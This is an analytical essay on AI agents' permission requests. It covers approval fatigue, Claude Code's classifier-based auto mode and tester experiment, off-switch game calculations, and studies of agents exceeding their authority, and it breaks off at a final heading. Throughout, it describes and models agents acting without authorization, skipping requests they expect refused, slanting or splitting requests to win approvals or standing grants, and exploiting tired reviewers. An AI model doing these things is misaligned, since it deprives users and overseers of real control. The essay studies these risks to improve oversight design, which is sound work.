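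A developer can close some of these channels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a second model called a classifier reviews the proposed actions in place of the user, except those that fixed rules already allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorized. Restricting version P to a fixed form would have a similar effect, but the assistant could still choose when to send the form.

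### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) has the largest set of approval figures. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude submits for approval before starting work. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate for prompts at 93 per cent. The 97 per cent covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have switched some prompts off.

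Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if 97 per cent of the commands were fine. The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that people do reject requests about the direction of the work, though some may have rejected a plan only because they wanted it revised.

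In the model above, these rates would give the agent more to gain from influencing approval of plans than of prompts. A push that multiplies the odds by 3.5 would raise approval of plans from 61 to 85 per cent, worth 2.4 points at a gain of 10. It would raise approval of prompts from 97 to 99 per cent, worth 0.2 points. This calculation assumes that a plan and a single command are worth the same to the agent, but a plan is usually worth more.

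To test whether people notice a request they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

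The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked six that the classifier had allowed. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline over a session fits *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to what they approve as requests accumulate. But testers already approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, so fatigue can explain at most the further rise to 95 per cent. It may explain less, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster throughout.

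The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer working with her own files, because they were paid to complete sessions in an environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6 per cent figure is good evidence that a permission prompt can fail badly as a safeguard, but it is a poor estimate of how often developers miss dangerous commands at work.

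Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

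The company has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, and it published them to justify making auto mode the default. It also argues that auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption and that customers who use it produce more. The company was more cautious in an earlier post, which reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's authorization. It wrote there that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

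### Inattention and manipulation

None of these figures shows that Claude manipulated anyone. In the experiment, researchers planted the dangerous text, so the agent did not choose it. A high approval rate also does not measure any of the four criteria that Carroll and colleagues use, since people can approve by reflex whether or not the agent had an incentive to influence them. Evidence of manipulation would have to show that the agent chose its requests for their effect on the answer, for instance by changing its appeal when the old one stopped working.

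An agent has little reason to slant its requests when the approver is inattentive, however. If people approve 97 per cent of requests whatever the text says, better wording can add at most 0.3 points for a request with a gain of 10. The agent has more reason to ask for things that an attentive person would refuse, and to ask for them late. In the experiment, approval of dangerous commands rose from about 83 to 95 per cent over a session. If fatigue caused that rise, an agent that saved a questionable request for the end would gain 1.2 points without using misleading wording.

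This weakens the argument that asking for permission makes influence easier to see. Ana knows when to watch for influence only if she reads the 20 requests. She probably does read 20 a year, but a developer may get dozens in an afternoon and not read them all.

### Who reads the requests

Researchers without a product to sell have found similar habits, mostly by asking people about them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

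Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. Wu and colleagues tested 77 combinations of a development activity and a type of action, and found this association in 48 of them. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents also reviewed less closely: 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

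Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of an agent's changes) were less likely to approve four types of action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. If people do what they say, they are more careful with the requests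 where it matters. Most of Anthropic's testers were not careful with a clearly dangerous command, though they were a different group doing a different job.

People without a software background may do better when the request is in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions involving email, purchases, private data and the like. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the actions were milder and more than a third of them were out of bounds. People who keep finding things to refuse have more reason to keep reading than a developer who sees one bad command in a hundred.

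Yan's prompts described each action without recommending approval. The results therefore show how people respond to fairly neutral requests, and an agent that chose its own wording might get more actions approved.

### When tired approvals become training data

An agent might exploit a reviewer's inattention, and training could teach it to do so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as a potential feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by task completion, disapproval rates and other signals from users. A tired reviewer may accept any explanation that reads fluently, even for a plan that an alert reviewer might reject. If developers treat that approval as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These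 make it harder for people to judge what they are approving, so their later approvals are an even less reliable signal.

Suppose that Ana, when alert, approves 95 per cent of requests for good transfers and 20 per cent of requests for bad ones. This difference of 75 percentage points gives the assistant a strong reason to propose good transfers. When tired, she approves 97 per cent of the good ones and 92 per cent of the bad ones, a difference of only five points. If a smoother summary also raises her approval by five points, training on the answers she gives when tired rewards the assistant as much for the summary as for picking a good transfer over a bad one.

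This result can occur even if no developer wants it and the agent plans nothing about Ana. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it arises whenever the measured target, such as approval, diverges from the intended one, such as a correct action that someone has properly checked. Training reinforces the wording that got a yes, so that wording becomes more common. This is another case of user maximization, in which the training process does the maximizing.

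The paper argues that this loop exists but does not measure it. Its separate links have some support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that validated them too readily. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude by Sharma and colleagues, in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Neither concerns permission requests. The loop also depends on developers using approvals for training or evaluation, so a company that used its permission clicks for neither would break it.

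A system that learns to predict a user's permission decisions could have the same problem even if the agent is not retrained. If Ana approves 40 transfers in a row because she is tired of reading about them, the system will infer that she is happy with such transfers and stop asking. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

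Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that following a plan with many steps while it runs is much harder than judging a web page. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have switched from reading requests to watching the work, which could be a better use of their attention.

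Checking approvals against other evidence can also weaken the loop. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They also propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change how they work just to score well on it.

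### Fewer and better-placed requests

Many researchers would respond to approval fatigue by asking people less often and at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping sign-off for decisions that need human judgement, although they doubt that better tools are enough. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reaches a similar view from a survey of 21 agent systems already in use, 15 of which asked for approval while the agent worked. Wang, Li and Tian describe users as caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled agents. They still want to keep people involved, because only the user knows what she wants and because an attacker who can manipulate an agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. They propose that automated filters handle the clear cases and people handle the rest.

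Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested where to put the checks. They first watched eight people supervise agents, and seven disliked waiting until the end to confirm the result. When something was wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning to look for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the user's expected time. Each check takes a few seconds. A mistake takes longer to fix the later it is noticed, because it has to be found and corrected and the steps after it redone. Given the chance that each step is right, an algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total. In their shopping task, the agent had eight steps and got each one right 87.5 per cent of the time. It would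 complete all eight without a mistake only about 34 per cent of the time, so leaving the only check to the end would usually mean redoing some of the work.

Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game, both with the algorithm's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of the participants preferred them. Each confirmation took 38 per cent less time, because people only had to review the most recent steps. The checkpoints saved about 29 per cent of the time when the mistake came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 per cent slower when it came late.

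This is good evidence that the placement of a check matters, but weaker evidence for asking less often. Zhou and colleagues compared the better design with a single check at the end, so the better design asked people *more* often. They compared other schedules only in simulations. Participants also confirmed steps that the agent had already taken, whereas a permission request comes before the action, which matters when the action is hard to undo. The model counts only time, not the harm from a bad action that someone approves, and the simulated agents had nothing to gain from approval.

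Yan's study gives a reason to be cautious about reducing requests. Another group of participants decided in advance whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask, or was forbidden to act for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, against 18 for those who approved every action. Yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach, and of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The designs differed in several ways, so the result does not show that fewer prompts made people less careful, but the 39 per cent cut did not make the remaining prompts work better.

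Making fewer requests also raises the stakes of each one. Suppose Ana's assistant replaces ten requests worth 1 point each with one request worth 10. If slanted wording would raise the probability that she approves any request from 0.90 to 0.97, the assistant gains an expected 0.7 points in total either way, but the whole incentive to slant the wording now applies to a single message. Merging the requests reduces that incentive only if Ana reads the single request more closely and is harder to sway as a result. Merging also allows bundling. If she wants nine of the transfers but would have refused the tenth, she may approve all ten to get the nine, unless the request lets her strike one out.

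## Asking less often: unapproved action and standing permissions

A developer can reduce the number of requests by merging them or placing them better. An agent can also make fewer requests, and so avoid refusals, by acting without permission or by getting the person to approve a whole class of actions in advance. Whether the agent gains from this depends on how much a request is worth compared with acting at once, which a simple game lets us calculate.

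### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, announce the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims only to do what is best for her, but only she knows U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game covers any situation where an agent can leave a decision to a human, so pressing the switch can stand for refusing a request.

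Let π(U) be the probability that she approves an action worth U. If the robot asks, the action goes ahead with that probability, and otherwise nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth E[π(U)U], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If the robot doesn't ask, it should act when the action is good on average and do nothing when it isn't, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its gain from asking is

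Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose Ana's assistant has this aim, and a transfer is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Making the transfer without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If Ana always judges correctly, she approves only the good transfer, and asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs 30 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3. If she approves 97 per cent of good and bad transfers alike, asking is worth 0.97 × 2 = 1.94, so the assistant does better by not asking. The table also includes Ana's alert and tired approval rates from the example of training on tired approvals.

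| Ana as a reviewer | Approves a good transfer | Approves a bad transfer | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Alert | 95% | 20% | 4.90 | 2.90 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 70% | 30% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Tired | 97% | 92% | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Approves 97% of everything | 97% | 97% | 1.94 | −0.06 |

These figures leave out the time and attention Ana spends answering questions. If answering each question takes time and attention worth 1.5 to her, asking is worth only 1.5 when she is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the assistant should act without asking. It should still ask when she is alert. When she is tired, asking isn't worthwhile if the time and attention it takes are worth more than 0.14.

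If the reviewer is always right, the robot never loses by asking, because she refuses exactly the actions that would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, however confident the robot is, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If her answer instead has nothing to do with U, asking is worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and doing nothing.

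Wängberg and colleagues extend the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of errors. Suppose an action is good with probability g, in which case it gains G on average, and otherwise loses L on average. Suppose also that the person correctly approves a good action with probability a and correctly refuses a bad one with probability b. When acting is better than doing nothing, asking is better still if

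(1 − g) × b × L > g × (1 − a) × G.

The left side is the harm that her correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the benefit that her mistaken refusals lose. For the reviewer who approves 97 per cent of everything, these are 0.12 and 0.18, so her refusals lose more than they prevent. Claude Code users also approve 97 per cent of prompts, but asking them may still be worthwhile, because the few commands they reject may be the bad ones.

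How often a person errs may depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the probability that an imperfect person approves an action worth U as π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. With β at 12, Ana would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time on a transfer worth +10 or −10, but about 48 per cent of the time on one worth +1 or −1. Asking is better here only if she errs less than 40 per cent of the time, so the assistant should ask about the large transfer and make the small one without asking. The rule resembles the advice to save human sign-off for important decisions. It depends on people being more careful when more is at stake, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

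### Reasons to skip the request

The robot in the game shares the person's interests, but version P may not. Its developer awards it one point for each completed transfer, whatever the transfer is worth to Ana. If it asks, it earns the point only if she agrees. On the earlier figures, the assistant would complete 16 transfers a year by asking plainly and 20 by never asking. Never asking would therefore earn it the same four extra points as slanting its requests.

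All four points come from transfers that Ana would refuse, so the assistant has the most reason to skip the requests that matter most to her. The developer can prevent this with software that blocks every transfer without a recorded yes, or remove the incentive with a penalty. If the penalty is K points and the developer detects an unapproved transfer with probability q, skipping a request that Ana would certainly refuse raises the assistant's expected score only if q × K is less than 1.

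An agent whose only goal is Ana's good can also have a reason to skip a request, if it is certain what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a robot is certain of U, the action's value to the person, asking is optimal only if the person always decides correctly. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery school should not offer the child an off switch. Similarly, if the assistant is certain that a transfer is worth +10 to Ana, and she errs 30 per cent of the time, asking her is worth 7 on average and acting without asking is worth 10. If a rule requires her permission, the assistant can still recover the missing 3 points by talking her into a yes, so even a well-meaning agent can have a reason to manipulate her.

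Uncertainty weakens that reason. If the assistant could word its request so that Ana always agreed, it would learn nothing from her answer, and asking would be worth 2, the same as acting at once. When she is alert, a plain request is worth 4.9, so the slanted wording would lose 2.9 points, which is the gain from asking in the table. When she is tired, it would lose only 0.14. An assistant that shares her interests but is unsure what they are therefore has good reason to ask honestly while she is a good judge, and almost none once she has stopped reading.

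### When neither side knows everything

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the best policy can involve acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, each equally likely, and only the assistant knows which. If the assistant runs the code, both receive the payoff below, and otherwise they receive 0.

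| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 expects the code to be worth −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0, and she refuses if she is on version 1.0 and approves if she is on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

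This result would change if the assistant could say in its request which version the code was for. The user would then approve the code only when it matched her system, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. A prompt that shows a command but not its effect on the user's files gives the user much less information than that.

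Partial improvements in what a person and an assistant know or can tell each other may lead the assistant to ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which this is the best policy after the person gains information, after the assistant loses some, or after the two gain a limited way to communicate. Their assistant never acts against the user's interests, because the two share every payoff. But a reviewer who saw it run the older code without permission could not tell it apart from an assistant that skipped the request because it expected the user to refuse. The game also assumes that asking does not lower the payoff, an assumption that Garber and colleagues note is necessary for the main results of the original game.

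### How often agents exceed their authority

Researchers have begun to measure how often real agents do things that nobody authorized. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorize. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

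In the test environment, the agent can technically take the forbidden action, but there is always an authorized way to finish the task. A language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it. It approves proposals within the instruction and refuses forbidden ones. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent). Another model judged from the records whether the agent had exceeded its authority, and its judgment matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

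Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents were not clearly more careful when the stakes were higher. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach, the rates were 17.9 per cent when it would and 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that asked whenever the off-switch calculation favoured asking would have shown a larger gap.

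Agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of those runs and in 21.6 per cent of the others. The association held after adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task. Zhang and colleagues caution that it does not show that asking causes better behaviour, and call for studies with real users first. The study's simulated user always answers, never tires and cannot be swayed by how an agent frames a request.

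The 14.0 per cent rate for agents that asked includes many that asked too late. Of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and exceeded its authority, 214 (68.4 per cent) contained no question until after the first unauthorized action. If those 214 are counted as runs without a question, the rates of exceeding authority become 4.9 per cent for agents that asked in time and 25.2 per cent for the rest. This overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that exceeds its authority in its first few steps has had little chance to ask.

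Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied the narrower question of how agents behave when their instructions do or do not spell out what they may touch. They wrote 76 scenarios in which a coding agent receives a harmless request. In one, the agent is asked to tidy a folder that also holds the only copy of some passwords. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to.

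Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 exceeded its scope in 0.0 per cent of runs with the statement and 17.1 per cent without it. The rates for two other models in the same product rose from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent without it. The size of this effect depends on the scenarios, which the researchers had picked by hand. When they also varied features such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

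In a larger set of 500 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared four products with their permission checks switched off. Three of them, including Claude Code, exceeded their scope in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs. The fourth, OpenHands, is designed to stop and ask whether to continue, and it exceeded its scope in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that the software around a model can matter more than the model.

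### Avoiding the question or misjudging the scope

The results of either study could come from agents that avoid asking because they expect a refusal, or from agents that don't realize they need to ask. Only avoidance would be evidence of the pressure described above, in which an agent skips a request because a refusal would leave it worse off. Neither study tested for avoidance, which would require changing the chance of a refusal while keeping the limits of the agent's authority clear, and seeing whether the agent asked less often as refusals became more likely.

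Qu and colleagues' result suggests that the agents misjudged the scope of their permission. Removing the statement of consent took away information about what the user allowed, but it didn't make a refusal more likely or worse for the agents. If they had been trying to avoid refusals, they would have had at least as much reason to cross a boundary stated in the instructions, but they rarely did.

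The evidence from AuthorizationBench is more mixed. Some of its tasks invite misjudgement through vague instructions or tempting items next to the work. In others, the authorized route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, which could reward an agent for taking the shortcut. A separate check gives some indication that the violations are not random slips. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations. If agents had exceeded their authority at random about 19 per cent of the time, 47 per cent of the 720 agent-task pairs would have had at least one violation in three runs. Only 24.3 per cent did, so violations were concentrated in particular pairs. Either a consistent misreading of the instruction or a consistent preference for the shortcut would produce that pattern.

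Misjudgement can itself have a cause in the costs that training attaches to errors. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, study agents that look up more private data than a request needs, such as a user's transaction history when she has asked only for her balance. They suppose that an agent estimates the probability that each lookup is necessary, and makes the lookup if that probability exceeds

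c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻),

where c⁺ is the cost of an unnecessary lookup and c⁻ the cost of missing a necessary one. If a missing lookup costs nine times as much, the agent makes any lookup with more than a 10 per cent chance of being needed. Vaguer requests should then produce more excess, because more lookups seem possibly relevant. In tests of seven models, agents kept almost exactly to the necessary lookups when requests were precise and made about 2.7 times as many when requests were vague, although the necessary lookups were the same. The researchers present the formula as an interpretation and do not claim that the models compute it. They also use a strict standard, under which anything that the user's words do not literally require counts as excess.

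On this account, an agent can exceed its authority without trying to influence or avoid the person's answer, because its training penalized leaving something out more than doing too much. A clearer scope or a larger penalty for overstepping would then fix this, whereas an agent that avoids refusals would need a block or a penalty it could not evade.

### What a standing grant costs

An agent can also stop asking because the person has given it standing permission. If this spares her n questions, each of which takes c in time and attention, it saves her n × c. In exchange, she gives up her chance to refuse any single action that the permission covers.

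In the earlier example, Ana's grant replaced 12 transfer requests with one, saving her 11 questions. Suppose that each question is a burden of 0.5 to her and that each transfer is as uncertain as the one in the off-switch example. The grant then spares her a burden of 5.5. When she is alert, her power to refuse is worth 2.9 per transfer, or 34.8 over the year, so she should keep answering the questions. When she is tired, she approves nearly everything, so that power is worth only 0.14 per transfer, or about 1.7 over the year, and the grant leaves her 3.8 better off.

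That calculation holds only if the assistant makes the same transfers as before. Without a grant, it has little reason to propose a transfer that Ana would certainly refuse. With one, it can make any transfer the grant allows, and a single additional transfer worth −10 would cancel her gain. The wording of the grant determines how much the assistant can move. Ana allowed transfers of up to $300 into savings whenever her balance passes $2,000, so the assistant can move $3,600 if that happens 12 times and $12,000 if it happens 40 times. It could also move $900 in three parts. A monthly limit or an expiry date would bound the total, as OpenAI's planned rules on spending and time periods would for purchases.

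The grant has a different value for the assistant. Suppose again that version P earns one point per completed transfer and that Ana agrees to 80 per cent of plain requests. Asking about each of the 12 transfers would earn it 9.6 points on average, and the grant would earn it 12, a gain of 2.4. The same push as before multiplies the odds of a yes by 3.5. On a request for one transfer, it raises the chance of approval from 80 to 93 per cent and adds 0.13 points on average. On a request for the grant, if Ana is evenly undecided, it raises the chance from 50 to 78 per cent and adds 0.67 points. The assistant therefore gains five times as much by pushing for the grant, and the push needs to succeed only once.

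An agent may not need to slant that message. Ana accepts a standing grant if the trouble it saves outweighs the risk, and the assistant affects how much trouble she has. Suppose she expects to lose 8 under the grant from transfers she would have refused. Saving 11 questions at 0.5 each is worth only 5.5, so she would decline. But if the assistant divides the year's transfers into 30 smaller ones and asks about each, the grant would save her 29 questions, worth 14.5, and she would sensibly agree. Each request could be accurate and neutral. A reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the influence would come from the number of requests. None of the studies of approval fatigue described so far tested whether an agent would do this.

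### The permissions people have already given

Many people give broad standing permissions without any pressure from an agent. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule by hand that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

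Some of these rules cover much more than they appear to. A user might allow every command that starts with "python" because the agent often runs Python scripts. But a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere, so the rule allows almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command outright and another 43 per cent had rules like the Python one, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. The post doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

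Users made these choices themselves, and Anthropic's figures do not show that Claude sought any of the permissions or that the choices were careless. Someone who runs the agent in an isolated copy of a project may lose little if it makes a mistake, and by the off-switch calculation, letting it act would be the better choice. The figures do show that ordinary use of a product can remove most of the requests its design relies on. An agent that benefited from broad permissions would often already have them.

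Anthropic responded by shifting decisions from users and their rules to a classifier. Auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, has the classifier review the agent's actions and suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary commands. Narrower rules still apply. Claude Code returns to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. A standing grant no longer guarantees that an action goes ahead, so an agent has less to gain from obtaining one. The pressure then falls on the classifier, which doesn't get tired but can make mistakes.

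### Predicting the answer

A system could also ask less often and still follow the person's own standards, by predicting her answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, mentioned in the first section as a mixture of the two designs, tests how well this works for requests to share personal data. In the study, 205 people recruited online were asked to train an imaginary assistant. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always.

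People's willingness to grant standing permissions varied with the subject and with whether they thought the task needed the data. On average, they chose "always share" for 55.6 per cent of requests about entertainment but 22.2 per cent of those about finance. When a task did not need the requested data, participants who recognised this chose "always share" 16.6 per cent of the time. Those who thought the data was necessary did so 30.2 per cent of the time, and they agreed to share in some form in about 78 per cent of cases. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so more trusting people may have been more likely to think the data was necessary. But the gap suggests that an agent could get more standing permissions by convincing people that its tasks require them.

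The prediction system combines two models. A language model receives the person's past decisions and facts such as her age group and how much she values privacy. A second model finds people who have made similar decisions and recommends what they chose. The researchers tested the combination on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, leaving out every decision to share or refuse only once. The test therefore covered only firm preferences, which are probably easier to predict than hesitant ones.

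*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports that its system predicted people's decisions about sharing data with 85.1 per cent accuracy. Always predicting a yes would have been right 69 per cent of the time. The errors that matter most for permission are those where the system shares data the person would have withheld, which happened in 15.2 per cent of refusals. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent on high-confidence predictions, but those covered only 25.9 per cent of requests, so the person would still have to answer the other 74.1 per cent.

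Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the number of requests. If the results applied to money transfers, which the study did not test, the system would decide roughly five of Ana's 20 transfers a year without asking her and get one wrong about every three and a half years. For a developer whose agent needs permission 100 times a day, it would decide roughly 26 requests a day and get one or two of them wrong.

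In the terms of the off-switch game, the prediction replaces Ana's answer with an estimate of it. Suppose the system grants 85.2 per cent of what she would grant and 15.2 per cent of what she would refuse, as it did in the study, and that Ana would always decide correctly. Relying on it is then worth 4.5 in the transfer example, against 6 for asking her. Prediction is better whenever the burden of answering exceeds 1.5, and it is much better than asking her when she is tired, which is worth 2.14. This holds only if the system learned from decisions she made while paying attention, not from her tired approvals.

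When the prediction system settles a request, the permission-seeking agent becomes a preference-inferring one. Ana has not approved the particular transfer. The agent acts on an estimate of what she wants, and what influenced her earlier decisions also influences that estimate. The researchers assume that the prediction system is trustworthy and intend to keep it out of the language model's reach. That would stop an agent from altering a prediction directly, but not from choosing what to ask Ana about while the system was still learning.

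The study gives a hint of how much that choice could matter. Without any past decisions to learn from, the system was right 66.9 per cent of the time, and decisions on one to four tasks raised this by 10.8 percentage points. It did worst for people whose choices differed between topics. One participant generally shared data about smart homes, travel and health but refused requests about finance, shopping and social life, and the system was right about that person only 49 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that when the system was given more decisions on topics where the participant shared freely, it predicted the same willingness on other topics. If an agent asked about light bulbs and holiday plans first, the system might therefore approve its later request for bank details without asking anyone.

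## Influence spread over all interaction when preferences are inferred

People who favour AI that infers preferences have a good reply to the worry that it will manipulate its user. If the user's preferences are already fixed and the AI is unsure what they are, it can raise its score only by finding out.

Suppose version I of Ana's assistant thinks it 60 per cent likely that she wants a plain deposit and 40 per cent likely that she wants a mixed portfolio, and scores 10 for choosing the plan she wants. Choosing the deposit at once scores 6 on average, and first asking a question that reveals her wish 90 per cent of the time scores 9. Praising deposits for a month would gain the assistant nothing, since it wouldn't change her wish. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot cannot alter U, the action's value to the person.

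The reply fails if praise can change what Ana wants. If a month of praise would make her want the deposit 95 per cent of the time, the assistant can expect 9.5 points from praising deposits and asking nothing, half a point more than from asking her honestly. It would also be right about her wishes more often, because the praise would have made them more predictable. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, the learning process is uninfluenceable while her wish is fixed and riggable once praise can change it.

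### Rewards that change with the person

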